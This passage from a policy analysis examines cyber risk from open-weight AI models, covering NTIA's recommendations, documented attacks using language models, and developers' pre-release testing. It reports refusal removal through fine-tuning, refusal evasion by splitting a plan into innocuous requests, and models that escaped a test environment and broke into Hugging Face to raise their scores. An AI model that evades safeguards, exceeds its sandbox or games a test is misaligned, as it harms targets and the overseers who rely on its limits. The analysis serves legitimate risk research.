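NTIA's most ambitious claim was that defenders could use open-weight models to find and fix otherwise undetected vulnerabilities at scale. The support for this claim is thin, because the attached footnote lists six papers on subjects such as fake news, watermarks for AI-written text and attacks on language models, none of which is about finding flaws in ordinary software. A 2022 paper by Deng on using language models for fuzzing, cited two footnotes earlier, is a better source. NTIA also cautioned that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally. Public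 weights might matter less to those companies than to smaller ones.

### An unclear risk and a decision not to restrict

NTIA concluded that the marginal cyber risk "remains unclear" and that it was uncertain how much any particular open-weight model would increase it. Kapoor and colleagues had called the risk low, an estimate that new evidence could show to be wrong. NTIA declined to estimate the risk, so its finding is compatible with either a low or a high risk.

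The two groups also judged different things. Kapoor and colleagues' "low" assessment applied to automated vulnerability discovery with the models of early 2024. NTIA considered phishing, malware, exploitation and attacks on AI models together, and took future releases into account.

In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA considered three options: restricting the weights of dual-use foundation models, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time".

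| | What it covers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Vulnerability discovery with current models | Low marginal risk |
| NTIA's cyber finding | Several kinds of attack, including with future models | Unclear marginal risk |
| NTIA's policy conclusion | All risks and benefits of open weights | No restriction for now |

The policy conclusion depends on who bears the burden of proof. NTIA wanted the government to consider intervening when marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits, and it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Under that standard, weights stay public by default while the evidence is inconclusive. An agency that placed the burden of proof on developers could have used the same evidence to advise them to wait before releasing weights.

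One argument for delaying release by default is that a government can end the delay if it learns that a model is safe, whereas nobody can withdraw weights after release if the model proves dangerous. On the other side, NTIA argued that a ban would cut off much of the research needed to understand the risk. It would also deprive smaller firms and academics of models they could study and adapt. NTIA added that the effectiveness of restrictions would depend significantly on how far other countries agreed on them, because the causes and effects of AI risk cross borders.

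### Turning uncertainty into monitoring

NTIA proposed that the government deal with the uncertainty by running a continuous cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it.

Agencies would collect evidence by doing their own research, paying for outside research and standardising model testing. NTIA wanted agencies to encourage audits of the most capable closed models and to require those audits where the law allowed. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to track, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses before any indicator crossed its threshold.

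Leading indicators, which predict what open-weight models will be able to do, were the most important. The abilities of closed models are the obvious candidate, because open-weight models tend to match them later. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway". A restriction works best if it is imposed before any open-weight model has the ability in question, so the lag gives officials time to decide whether to impose one.

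NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* records that commenters disagreed about how far open models lag behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated the lag at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open-weight models, counted about 28 months before an open model approached GPT-2, but only eight months before Llama 2 rivalled GPT-3.5. Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate.

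In 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months. The executive order had given NTIA 270 days (about nine months) to consult the public and write its report. A government that took as long to respond to a warning sign in a closed model would finish after open-weight models had caught up, so it would have to set its thresholds and responses in advance.

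At the evaluation stage, officials would measure the runway and compare the indicators with their thresholds. They could then restrict access to certain models or weights, possibly under existing export law or a new act of Congress. They could also take measures that don't restrict models, such as improving the filters that catch phishing emails or making likely targets more resilient. NTIA thought these other measures would often be the most effective.

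NTIA did not set thresholds for cyberattacks. Its only worked example, meant to illustrate the method, concerned a person who uses AI to build an unspecified weapon. The two indicators were how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to buy. In the example, if someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon from legally unrestricted materials sold by a specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

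An equivalent measure for cyberattacks might be how much training someone needs to build a working exploit with the help of the best closed model. If that fell from years of professional experience to a short course, officials would have until open-weight models caught up to respond. They would have fewer options than in the weapon example, because an exploit requires no special materials that a supplier could withhold. They could restrict models or protect hospitals and other targets.

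The plan also needed staff and money. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

### US policy since the report

NTIA's proposals were only recommendations, and the Trump administration repealed Executive Order 14110, which had prompted them, in January 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged the release of open-weight models. Some testing continued at CAISI, which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. NTIA had relied on the institute for evaluations of leading models.

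The US government addressed cyber risk again in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order created a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that the order lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release.

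Open-weight models appear to be exempt from the White House's AI vetting plan. Three people familiar with the policy said the vetting would concentrate on top products from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies. Xinhua reported that the government might review exempt models later if their abilities jumped. These accounts are hard to check because the White House has not released the framework. In October 2026, Conner (2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers as an unknown in *The Many Open Questions*.

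Testing closed models first fits NTIA's idea of a leading indicator if officials use the results to prepare for the open-weight models that follow. But the exemption leaves out open-weight releases, for which early warning is most valuable. A developer can restrict a closed model that proves dangerous after release, but can't do the same once a model's weights are public.

Congress has been more concerned about where open-weight models come from. In September 2026, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. On November 20, two House committees published a joint report after an investigation that began in April. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees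 examined the models' origin, data and training, and how companies acquire them. Their case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

In the foreword to the committees' report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the two chairmen also cited an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits by itself. The developer judged its ability comparable to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. According to figures from the report in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), testers reduced the Zhipu model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

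The chairmen carried out part of a marginal test by comparing an open-weight model with a closed one, as NTIA's first condition requires. They concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lag no longer held in cybersecurity. A full test would also subtract what attackers could do with existing hacking tools and earlier open-weight models, and account for defenders' use of the same weights. The committees' five main findings, on adoption, cost, copying from American models, dependence and growing risk, are not framed as such a comparison.

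*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists proposals to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to record which models a product contains. These measures could protect organisations from hidden flaws in models they run themselves, the kind of accidental harm that CISA had described to NTIA, but they would not prevent an attacker from downloading Zhipu's weights.

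The committees also want an American open-weight initiative because they found that the highest-ranked American open-weight model placed tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. If the initiative succeeded, it would make more capable weights available to the public, including attackers. Under NTIA's third condition, the marginal risk of those releases would depend on how much of the same ability Chinese models already provided.

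## Existing hacking tools and attacks that have used open models

Kapoor et al. and NTIA both argued that open-weight models might add little to cyber risk because attackers already had good tools. Both named Metasploit, and Kapoor et al. also named fuzzers. The strength of this argument depends on which parts of an attack those tools automate and what attackers have done with open-weight models since 2024.

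### What fuzzers and Metasploit do

A fuzzer needs a program it can run, some starting inputs and a way to detect errors. To test the hospital's image viewer, an engineer first writes a harness, a short piece of code that passes each test file to the part of the program that opens images. The fuzzer randomly changes some bytes in a few valid images and runs the harness on each altered copy, often thousands of times a second. Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program each file reaches. If an altered file reaches code that no earlier file did, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further, so the tests gradually reach deeper into the program. Engineers usually add a tool that stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not, because many such errors cause no visible crash.

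After a few days of fuzzing, the engineer may have hundreds of crashes, many with the same cause. Someone still has to sort them, find the faults in the code and judge whether an attacker could exploit them. A fuzzer is also bad at finding bugs that don't cause a crash, such as one that lets a visitor open patient records without a password.

Metasploit is useful at a later stage. It is a library of ready-made exploits, mostly for publicly known flaws, and code an intruder might run after getting in. A tester picks the exploit that matches the target's software, enters the target's address and launches it. Metasploit can also scan a network for machines that may have a listed flaw, which is different from discovering a new one. Kapoor's group mentioned Metasploit in a discussion of vulnerability discovery, which makes finding vulnerabilities sound more automated than it was.

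Neither tool writes new exploits, since a fuzzer only produces crashes and Metasploit only includes exploits that people have already written.

### Who has benefited from the older tools

The best evidence that fuzzing helps defenders comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has run for open-source projects since 2016. Maintainers supply the harnesses, Google runs them continuously, and the service reports crashes privately to the maintainers before publishing them. By the project's own count, it had helped maintainers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025.

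Nobody publishes an equivalent count for attackers, who have no reason to report what their fuzzers find. The figures therefore show that defenders gained a great deal from fuzzing, but not that they gained more than attackers.

Tools that carry out attacks have a more mixed record. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that professional testers use to control computers after breaking into them, and criminals have used unlicensed copies for years. In one week in June 2024, an international police operation coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency, alerted service providers in 27 countries to 690 internet addresses linked to these copies. The providers had taken down 593 of the addresses by the end of the week.

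Criminals can also rent ransomware from its developers, who supply the malware and the servers behind it for a subscription fee or a share of the ransoms. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) attributes 44% of the world's ransomware incidents in 2022 to one such business, LockBit.

The claim that attackers were already well equipped is therefore convincing for ransomware and for known flaws on unpatched machines, but less so for unknown flaws, where experts still had to do much of the work even with the older tools.

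### Where language models differ

Fuzzing an unfamiliar program takes programming skill, and using Metasploit requires knowing which exploit works on which machine. A language model can take a request in ordinary language and explain what to do next. Bengio and colleagues report that underground marketplaces already sell packaged AI tools that reduce the skill needed for an attack. But Metasploit and rented ransomware did this earlier, so in this respect language models continue an older trend.

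Fuzzers and language models differ more clearly in the kinds of flaw they can find. Both can find memory errors like the one in the image viewer, but language models can also find logic flaws, where the program runs as written but the programmer made a wrong assumption. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login code that let a user with a valid password skip the second login step. Nothing crashes when someone uses this exception, so a fuzzer has little to detect. Google's analysts think leading language models are good at finding such flaws because they can work out what the developer intended and notice code that contradicts it. They add that the models still struggle with the complicated access rules of large companies.

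A language model can also attempt to write new exploits, which fuzzers and Metasploit leave to a person. The two House committees cited a finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself. This finding is important because no collection of existing exploits gives an attacker that ability.

The last difference is in attacks with many steps. A fuzzer or a Metasploit exploit does one job, and then a person reads the result and decides what to try next. An AI agent, a model connected to tools it can operate, can decide this itself. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that agents did this unreliably. The agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help.

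Attackers can use AI models together with conventional security tools. Competing AI systems could use such tools in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to Bengio and colleagues, one system working without human help found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that were already there. The relevant comparison is therefore between an attacker who has only a fuzzer and one who also has a model to run it.

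### LAMEHUG

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, identified an attack on the country's security and defence sector. The attacker used a compromised email account to send government bodies an attachment that appeared to come from a ministry but contained malware, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (CERT-UA, 2025) links the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that CERT-UA says Russian special services control.

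The LAMEHUG malware sent built-in task descriptions, written in ordinary language, to a language model, which returned commands for the infected computer to run. The commands collected information about the computer and copied documents from common folders. Security Affairs' *LameHug* identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which the malware reached through the hosting service Hugging Face. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques, lists the same model and service. This identification is firm because a program that queries a hosted model has to name the model in its request, and analysts who have the program can read that request.

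APT28 could have done the same with ordinary code. The task descriptions were fixed, so the attackers knew in advance what the malware should do, and short scripts for listing a computer's hardware and copying its documents are easy to write. The model may have made the malware harder for antivirus software to recognise, since the commands were not in the file.

A closed model could probably have supplied the commands too, because each request resembled one a system administrator might make. Since LAMEHUG depended on a hosting service, that service could have blocked its access, just as the provider of a closed model could. The attackers gained little from the weights being public, except that they could have moved to another host of the same model.

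### PromptLock

A month later, the security company ESET found samples of the research prototype that Raz and colleagues had built at New York University for *Ransomware 3.0*, and announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, under the name PromptLock. The samples had appeared on VirusTotal and used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI had released that month, according to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* recounts that ESET learned two days after its announcement that nobody had used PromptLock in an attack.

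A program by Raz and colleagues hands control to a language model once it is running on a victim's computer. The model surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, writes code to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and drafts a ransom note that refers to what it found. The researchers report that open-weight models could produce working components and carry out the whole sequence without a human operator.

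Raz and colleagues assumed that the victim's computer was already infected and connected to the internet, and their experiment left out gaining higher privileges, evading security software and spreading to other machines. Intrusions often fail at these steps, so the prototype automates a smaller part of an attack than the phrase "without human involvement" suggests.

Ordinary ransomware has encrypted files since 1989, and criminals can rent it. The prototype differs in that its code changes on every run and no person has to study the victim's files. Raz and colleagues expect this to make it profitable to attack victims who previously had too little money to justify a criminal's time. If they are right, the added harm would come from more attacks on small targets, even if each attack were no more sophisticated than before.

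Raz and colleagues said they used only open-weight models because providers of hosted models block ransomware-related requests and suspend the accounts responsible. Anyone with ordinary hardware can download an open-weight model and repeat the attack without depending on another company. This is a direct argument that public weights matter, but they did not test it by trying the attack with closed models. They also avoided most refusals simply by making each request look legitimate and never showing the model the whole plan. This might also get past a closed model's refusals, although a provider could notice the pattern across many requests.

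### The criminal zero-day of 2026

Criminals were the first to find the login flaw that Google described, and several prominent criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once. Google's analysts discovered the criminals' exploit, alerted the software's maker and believe they may have prevented the attack. It was the first time they had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that they believed had been developed with the help of AI.

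Google had high confidence that the criminals had used a language model but did not identify it, saying only that it did not think the model was Gemini. Its evidence was the script's style, which included long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an official-looking severity score that the model had apparently made up. CrowdStrike reasoned similarly about the script it linked to Llama 2, although the invented score is a stronger clue than layout alone.

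An expert reading the code could have found the same flaw, but a fuzzer probably could not have. The case therefore weakens the claim that language models only duplicate older tools. It is not evidence about open weights in particular, because the model could have been open or closed.

### An agent running on DeepSeek

The most detailed public record of an attacker using an open-weight model comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In July 2026, it described a Chinese-speaking hacker who connected a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model operate a computer. The hacker gave the agent instructions through Telegram.

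Unit 42 could identify the model because the agent, when told to start a file server, mistakenly exposed the hacker's entire working directory to the internet. The directory included settings, target lists and logs of the agent's reasoning.

According to logs from one session in May, the agent downloaded a public exploit for one program, found 84 installations and identified one that looked vulnerable. The attack failed because of that installation's settings. The agent then decided that the program was not worth more effort, compared other recently disclosed flaws and chose one in a more popular program. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions to the agent before this switch. A search showed 25,209 possible targets in China. The agent sampled about 100 and found three running vulnerable versions, but failed again because the pages it needed to attack required a login.

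All the break-ins that Unit 42 could confirm came from the hacker's manual work with conventional scanners and scripts. The hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems belonging to others. The autonomous agent failed, but Unit 42 considers the failure narrow because targets with weaker settings would have been open to attack. It also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. The agent used known flaws and other people's exploits, much as a Metasploit user does, but it chose its own next step when an attempt failed.

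The hacker had also set up closed-model tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had routed their traffic through an intermediary to make it harder to trace. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. Unit 42 concluded that the hacker had probably settled on the most permissive model. Perez Izquierdo (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek y los hackers de Xi Jinping* that Anthropic's Claude had also refused similar tasks, but the logs Unit 42 recovered contain only connection tests and minor setup requests for Claude.

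However, the hacker used DeepSeek's own online service rather than running the model locally, so DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and closed the account, as OpenAI did. The case shows that whether a provider obstructs an attacker can depend on how strict the provider is. Public weights would have mattered if DeepSeek had blocked the hacker, who could then have used the same model through another host or on a private server.

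### State-linked groups and DeepSeek

According to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (August 2026), the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and malware development. Perez Izquierdo writes that Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, told reporters that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has very few safeguards against hacking.

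If AI caused the whole increase, it would be the largest effect in any of these cases. But comparing attacks before and after the groups adopted AI cannot separate its effect from that of new orders, more staff or better detection by TeamT5. The researchers also could not always tell which model a group had used. They inferred DeepSeek's role partly from its general popularity among Chinese hackers, who like that they can customise it. Customisation is an advantage of public weights, so the claim deserves attention, but the present evidence for it is weak.

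### Why the public record is incomplete

Investigators learned about the AI in each of these cases from something the user left behind.

| Case | Model | Where the model ran | Evidence of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5-Coder | A hosting service | Requests written into the malware |
| PromptLock (research) | gpt-oss-20b | A host or private server of the user's choice | The program's code and its creators' account |
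| Criminal zero-day | Unknown | Unknown | Style of the script |
| Hermes Agent campaign | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own service | Files the agent exposed |
| State-linked groups | Often unknown | Unknown | TeamT5's investigations |

No entry is a confirmed case of an attacker running an open-weight model on their own machines. Public weights matter most for this use, which is also the hardest to detect. If the hacker in Unit 42's case had run the model locally and the agent had not exposed its files, the victims would have seen only ordinary scans and attempts to use public exploits. They might not have been able to tell from that traffic whether a person, a script or a model had chosen the targets.

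Suppose, for illustration, that 50 groups use open-weight models through hosting services and 50 run them privately. If investigators identify the model in 20% of the hosted cases and 2% of the private ones, they will record 10 hosted cases and one private case. Private use would then appear to account for one case in eleven rather than half.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from companies that monitor their own closed models. Because Google can examine how people use Gemini, it can report that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits. Nobody can compile such a report for a model on a private server. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

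Some evidence suggests that private use is not yet universal. Google's analysts found attackers using intermediaries, free trials and automatically created accounts to get anonymous access to the best closed models. They would have less reason to do this if an open-weight model on their own hardware worked equally well. The public record understates private use by an unknown amount, but it can also overstate it, as ESET's announcement about PromptLock did.

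### Faster attacks or new ones

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI had mainly sped up or scaled existing attack methods rather than created new ones. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI, but they could not tell whether it had made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall. Attacks had increased, but better detection could explain some of the apparent increase.

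They judged the effect separately for different types of attack. In the theft of data and passwords, AI's contribution seemed limited and probably secondary to other causes, although some attackers would have been unlikely to act without it. In the development of exploits and malware, it was unclear whether AI had enabled attackers to carry out serious attacks beyond their own skill. These findings cover open and closed models together, so they set a rough upper limit on what open-weight models had contributed by then, subject to gaps in the record.

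The most automated real-world attack in Bengio and colleagues' review used a closed model. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an intruder had used its models to do 80–90% of the work of a break-in, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out from start to finish.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers were actively using malware that altered its behaviour while running. In May 2026, the group described PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Earlier malware for stealing from phones could not interpret an unfamiliar screen in this way. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY.

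In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face through a vulnerability, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). The models were looking for information that would improve their results on a cybersecurity test, and no person directed the break-in. It came only a few months after the finding that AI had not completed an attack by itself. Unlike the agent in Unit 42's case, these models succeeded against a real company.

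Both models were closed, so the incident does not show that open-weight models could do the same. But it weakens the case that AI can only assist human attackers, and open-weight models have tended to match closed models' abilities within months. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, can already complete some multi-step attacks in simulated networks. The security company Irregular found that it finished 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (October 2026).

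## Two developers' assessments before releasing open weights

Records of past attacks cannot show how much risk an unreleased model will add. Only the developer has the weights at that point, so the developer usually does the testing. In August 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models, and argued that releasing them would add little risk. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce the added risk by removing hacking material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model.

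### Why OpenAI trained its model to attack

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it, then measured its abilities. They call this training malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the published model refused dangerous requests, but the OpenAI team objects that a determined attacker will modify the model.

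The team mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be more skilled in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment for training models and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. An attacker who could build one would gain little from the release. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should always describe the attacker before testing, and proposes six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money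 and time. OpenAI's description covers skill, equipment and money but not how long the attacker would keep trying, which matters for one of the cyber results.

### The cyber tests

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver breaks a cipher, a program or a website to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI collected challenges from public competitions and trained the model on 264 of them. Some came from high school and university contests, and others had no stated level. They covered cryptography, attacks on programs and websites, and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). The team kept the professional-level challenges out of the training to use in the final test.

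The model worked in a terminal with penetration-testing software installed and could browse the web. People post solutions to old challenges online, so the team used o3, one of OpenAI's most capable closed models at the time, to list the websites that published them, and then blocked those sites.

The team also used five cyber ranges, rating four easy and one medium. The medium range simulated an online shop, and to complete it the model had to move between several machines by exploiting an unprotected server, leaked login details and an SQL injection flaw. The team expected that a security professional could complete all five ranges and most of the capture-the-flag challenges.

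Extra training raised the model's score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. No model succeeded on the ranges without hints.

Wallace and colleagues explain that the training helped little partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Web access didn't help much either, because the trained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from poor general competence, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. The team also trained the model on another model's successful solutions and had it choose between several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four percentage points.

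These results may still underestimate the worst case. The training set was small and included no real zero-day vulnerabilities, and the software around the model was simple. Wallace and colleagues note that other researchers had improved results by letting a model delegate tasks to sub-agents. The later discovery of flaws in Chrome with a mid-tier open-weight model shows how much the software around a model can contribute.

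Capture-the-flag scores also don't cover some kinds of misuse. Raz and colleagues' ransomware prototype, which used the smaller gpt-oss model, relied more on competent programming than on skill at finding security flaws.

### What 367 attempts would mean

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of the challenges at least once. They got this figure by fitting a curve to the scores they had:

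**share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)**

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α accounts for the model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, all attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones.

The team thought the need for so many attempts would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Hundreds of failed attacks on a hospital's server would give its security staff many chances to notice. But a well-resourced attacker using private machines to search open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, because each failure would use only computing time.

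An attacker can often test an exploit on a private copy of the software before attacking a live target. Someone targeting the hospital's image viewer could install a copy, run the model against it until the 367th attempt succeeded, and send the hospital only the file that worked. Needing 367 attempts is therefore a greater obstacle when the attacker cannot obtain a copy of the target, as with a company's internal systems.

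### A marginal claim with one closed comparison

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small, based on the model's ability both in absolute terms and relative to existing open-weight models. For biology, they tested three such models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. For cybersecurity, they compared gpt-oss only with o3.

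OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 because even the most capable released models were well below "High" in cybersecurity. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, High means that a model's abilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. If o3 was below that level and gpt-oss was no better than o3, then gpt-oss was below it too.

This reasoning supports a claim about absolute risk better than one about marginal risk. In an invented example, o3 solves 60% of the professional challenges and the fine-tuned gpt-oss solves 50%. If the best open-weight model already available solves 48%, the release adds little. If that model solves only 15%, the release gives attackers a large new ability that they can use without a provider watching. The comparison with o3 is the same in both cases. Applying NTIA's third condition, which concerns what a release adds to the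 weights people can already download, requires the missing score for the best available open-weight model.

The missing baseline matters less on the ranges, because a model that completes none without hints cannot score higher on that test than earlier open-weight models would have. It could still be more capable than those models, though not by enough to complete a range without hints.

The comparison with o3 is relevant to NTIA's first condition, that a risk must be greater with public weights than with a closed model. In the tests, o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so its refusals would have done little to stop someone making similar requests. The team did not measure how much protection OpenAI's monitoring of o3's users provided.

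In the biology comparison, the team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, because they lacked the capacity to repeat the work on every model. They acknowledged that this underestimates the rivals' worst-case abilities, which overstates gpt-oss's marginal risk. Zhang argues that marginal-risk comparisons in general need shared baselines, which are often difficult to establish.

Wallace and colleagues also warned developers to watch absolute risk, because open-weight models could reach High or beyond over a series of releases even if no single release was a clear jump. They wrote that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

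### Moonshot's filtered release

Fourteen months later, Moonshot AI had a model that was too capable at hacking for OpenAI's argument to apply. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of its open-weight Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which developers improve performance on particular kinds of task. Moonshot applied reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. British and American government testers had already assessed K3's hacking ability in July 2026, as recorded in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

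The new model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as its post-training increased. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That seems too generous, because the exercises trained the model in security, whatever their purpose.

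Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot announced the model about a week after the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware and finding vulnerabilities, so it may also have had political reasons for caution.

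To measure the effect, Moonshot used an exploit test of its own that it has not published. The tasks involved recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript code on servers. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It then had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing, with the usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores for four models:

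| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal (not released) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (another developer's open model) | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

DeepSeek's model is the most important comparison for marginal risk. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten it by 4.8 percentage points, but the released version trails it by 4.7. Filtering therefore kept the release from raising the highest score among these open models on this test. This comparison is better evidence on NTIA's third condition than OpenAI's cyber results, which included no rival open-weight model.

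The released model is far more capable than K3, however, and keeps about five-sixths of the unfiltered build's improvement over it. An attacker who had been relying on K3 would gain a great deal, unless they had already switched to DeepSeek's model.

The three-attempt limit may also make the filtering look more effective than it would be in practice. If the released model had the same chance of success on every task, it would need about a 43% chance per attempt to solve 81% of tasks within three attempts. Five attempts would raise the total to about 94%, more than the unfiltered build achieved in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty and models repeat their mistakes, so matching the unfiltered build would take more attempts than this calculation suggests. But an attacker with a private copy of the target could probably make up some of the lost skill by running the model for longer.

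The test used disclosed flaws and supplied hints, so it measured exploit development more than vulnerability discovery. The score is therefore most directly relevant to organisations that are slow to install patches.

According to Maier, Moonshot also defended the release by stating that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard, developers may release more capable models whenever closed models improve. The standard also doesn't distinguish between models whose use is monitored and models whose use is not.

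### After the weights appeared

Moonshot had promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their publication on Hugging Face the next day. The Chinese technology site IT Home had reported it at 8 a.m. Beijing time on November 5, when it was still November 4 in the United States.

*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) also reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall in Agent Arena, an outside ranking. Its placement is based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people used the model for real work. The ranking takes account of users' praise, complaints and corrections, as well as failed commands. The result suggests that the model is a competent agent, which would also help an attacker, but the ranking does not measure hacking.

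Outside researchers can now test the released model's hacking ability directly, but they cannot check how much the filtering reduced it because Moonshot has not released the unfiltered build.

The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 问舟 puts the weights at about 1.4 terabytes even after quantization, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Running it privately would therefore require powerful servers, which mainly well-funded groups could afford.

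### Whether hacking can be separated from coding

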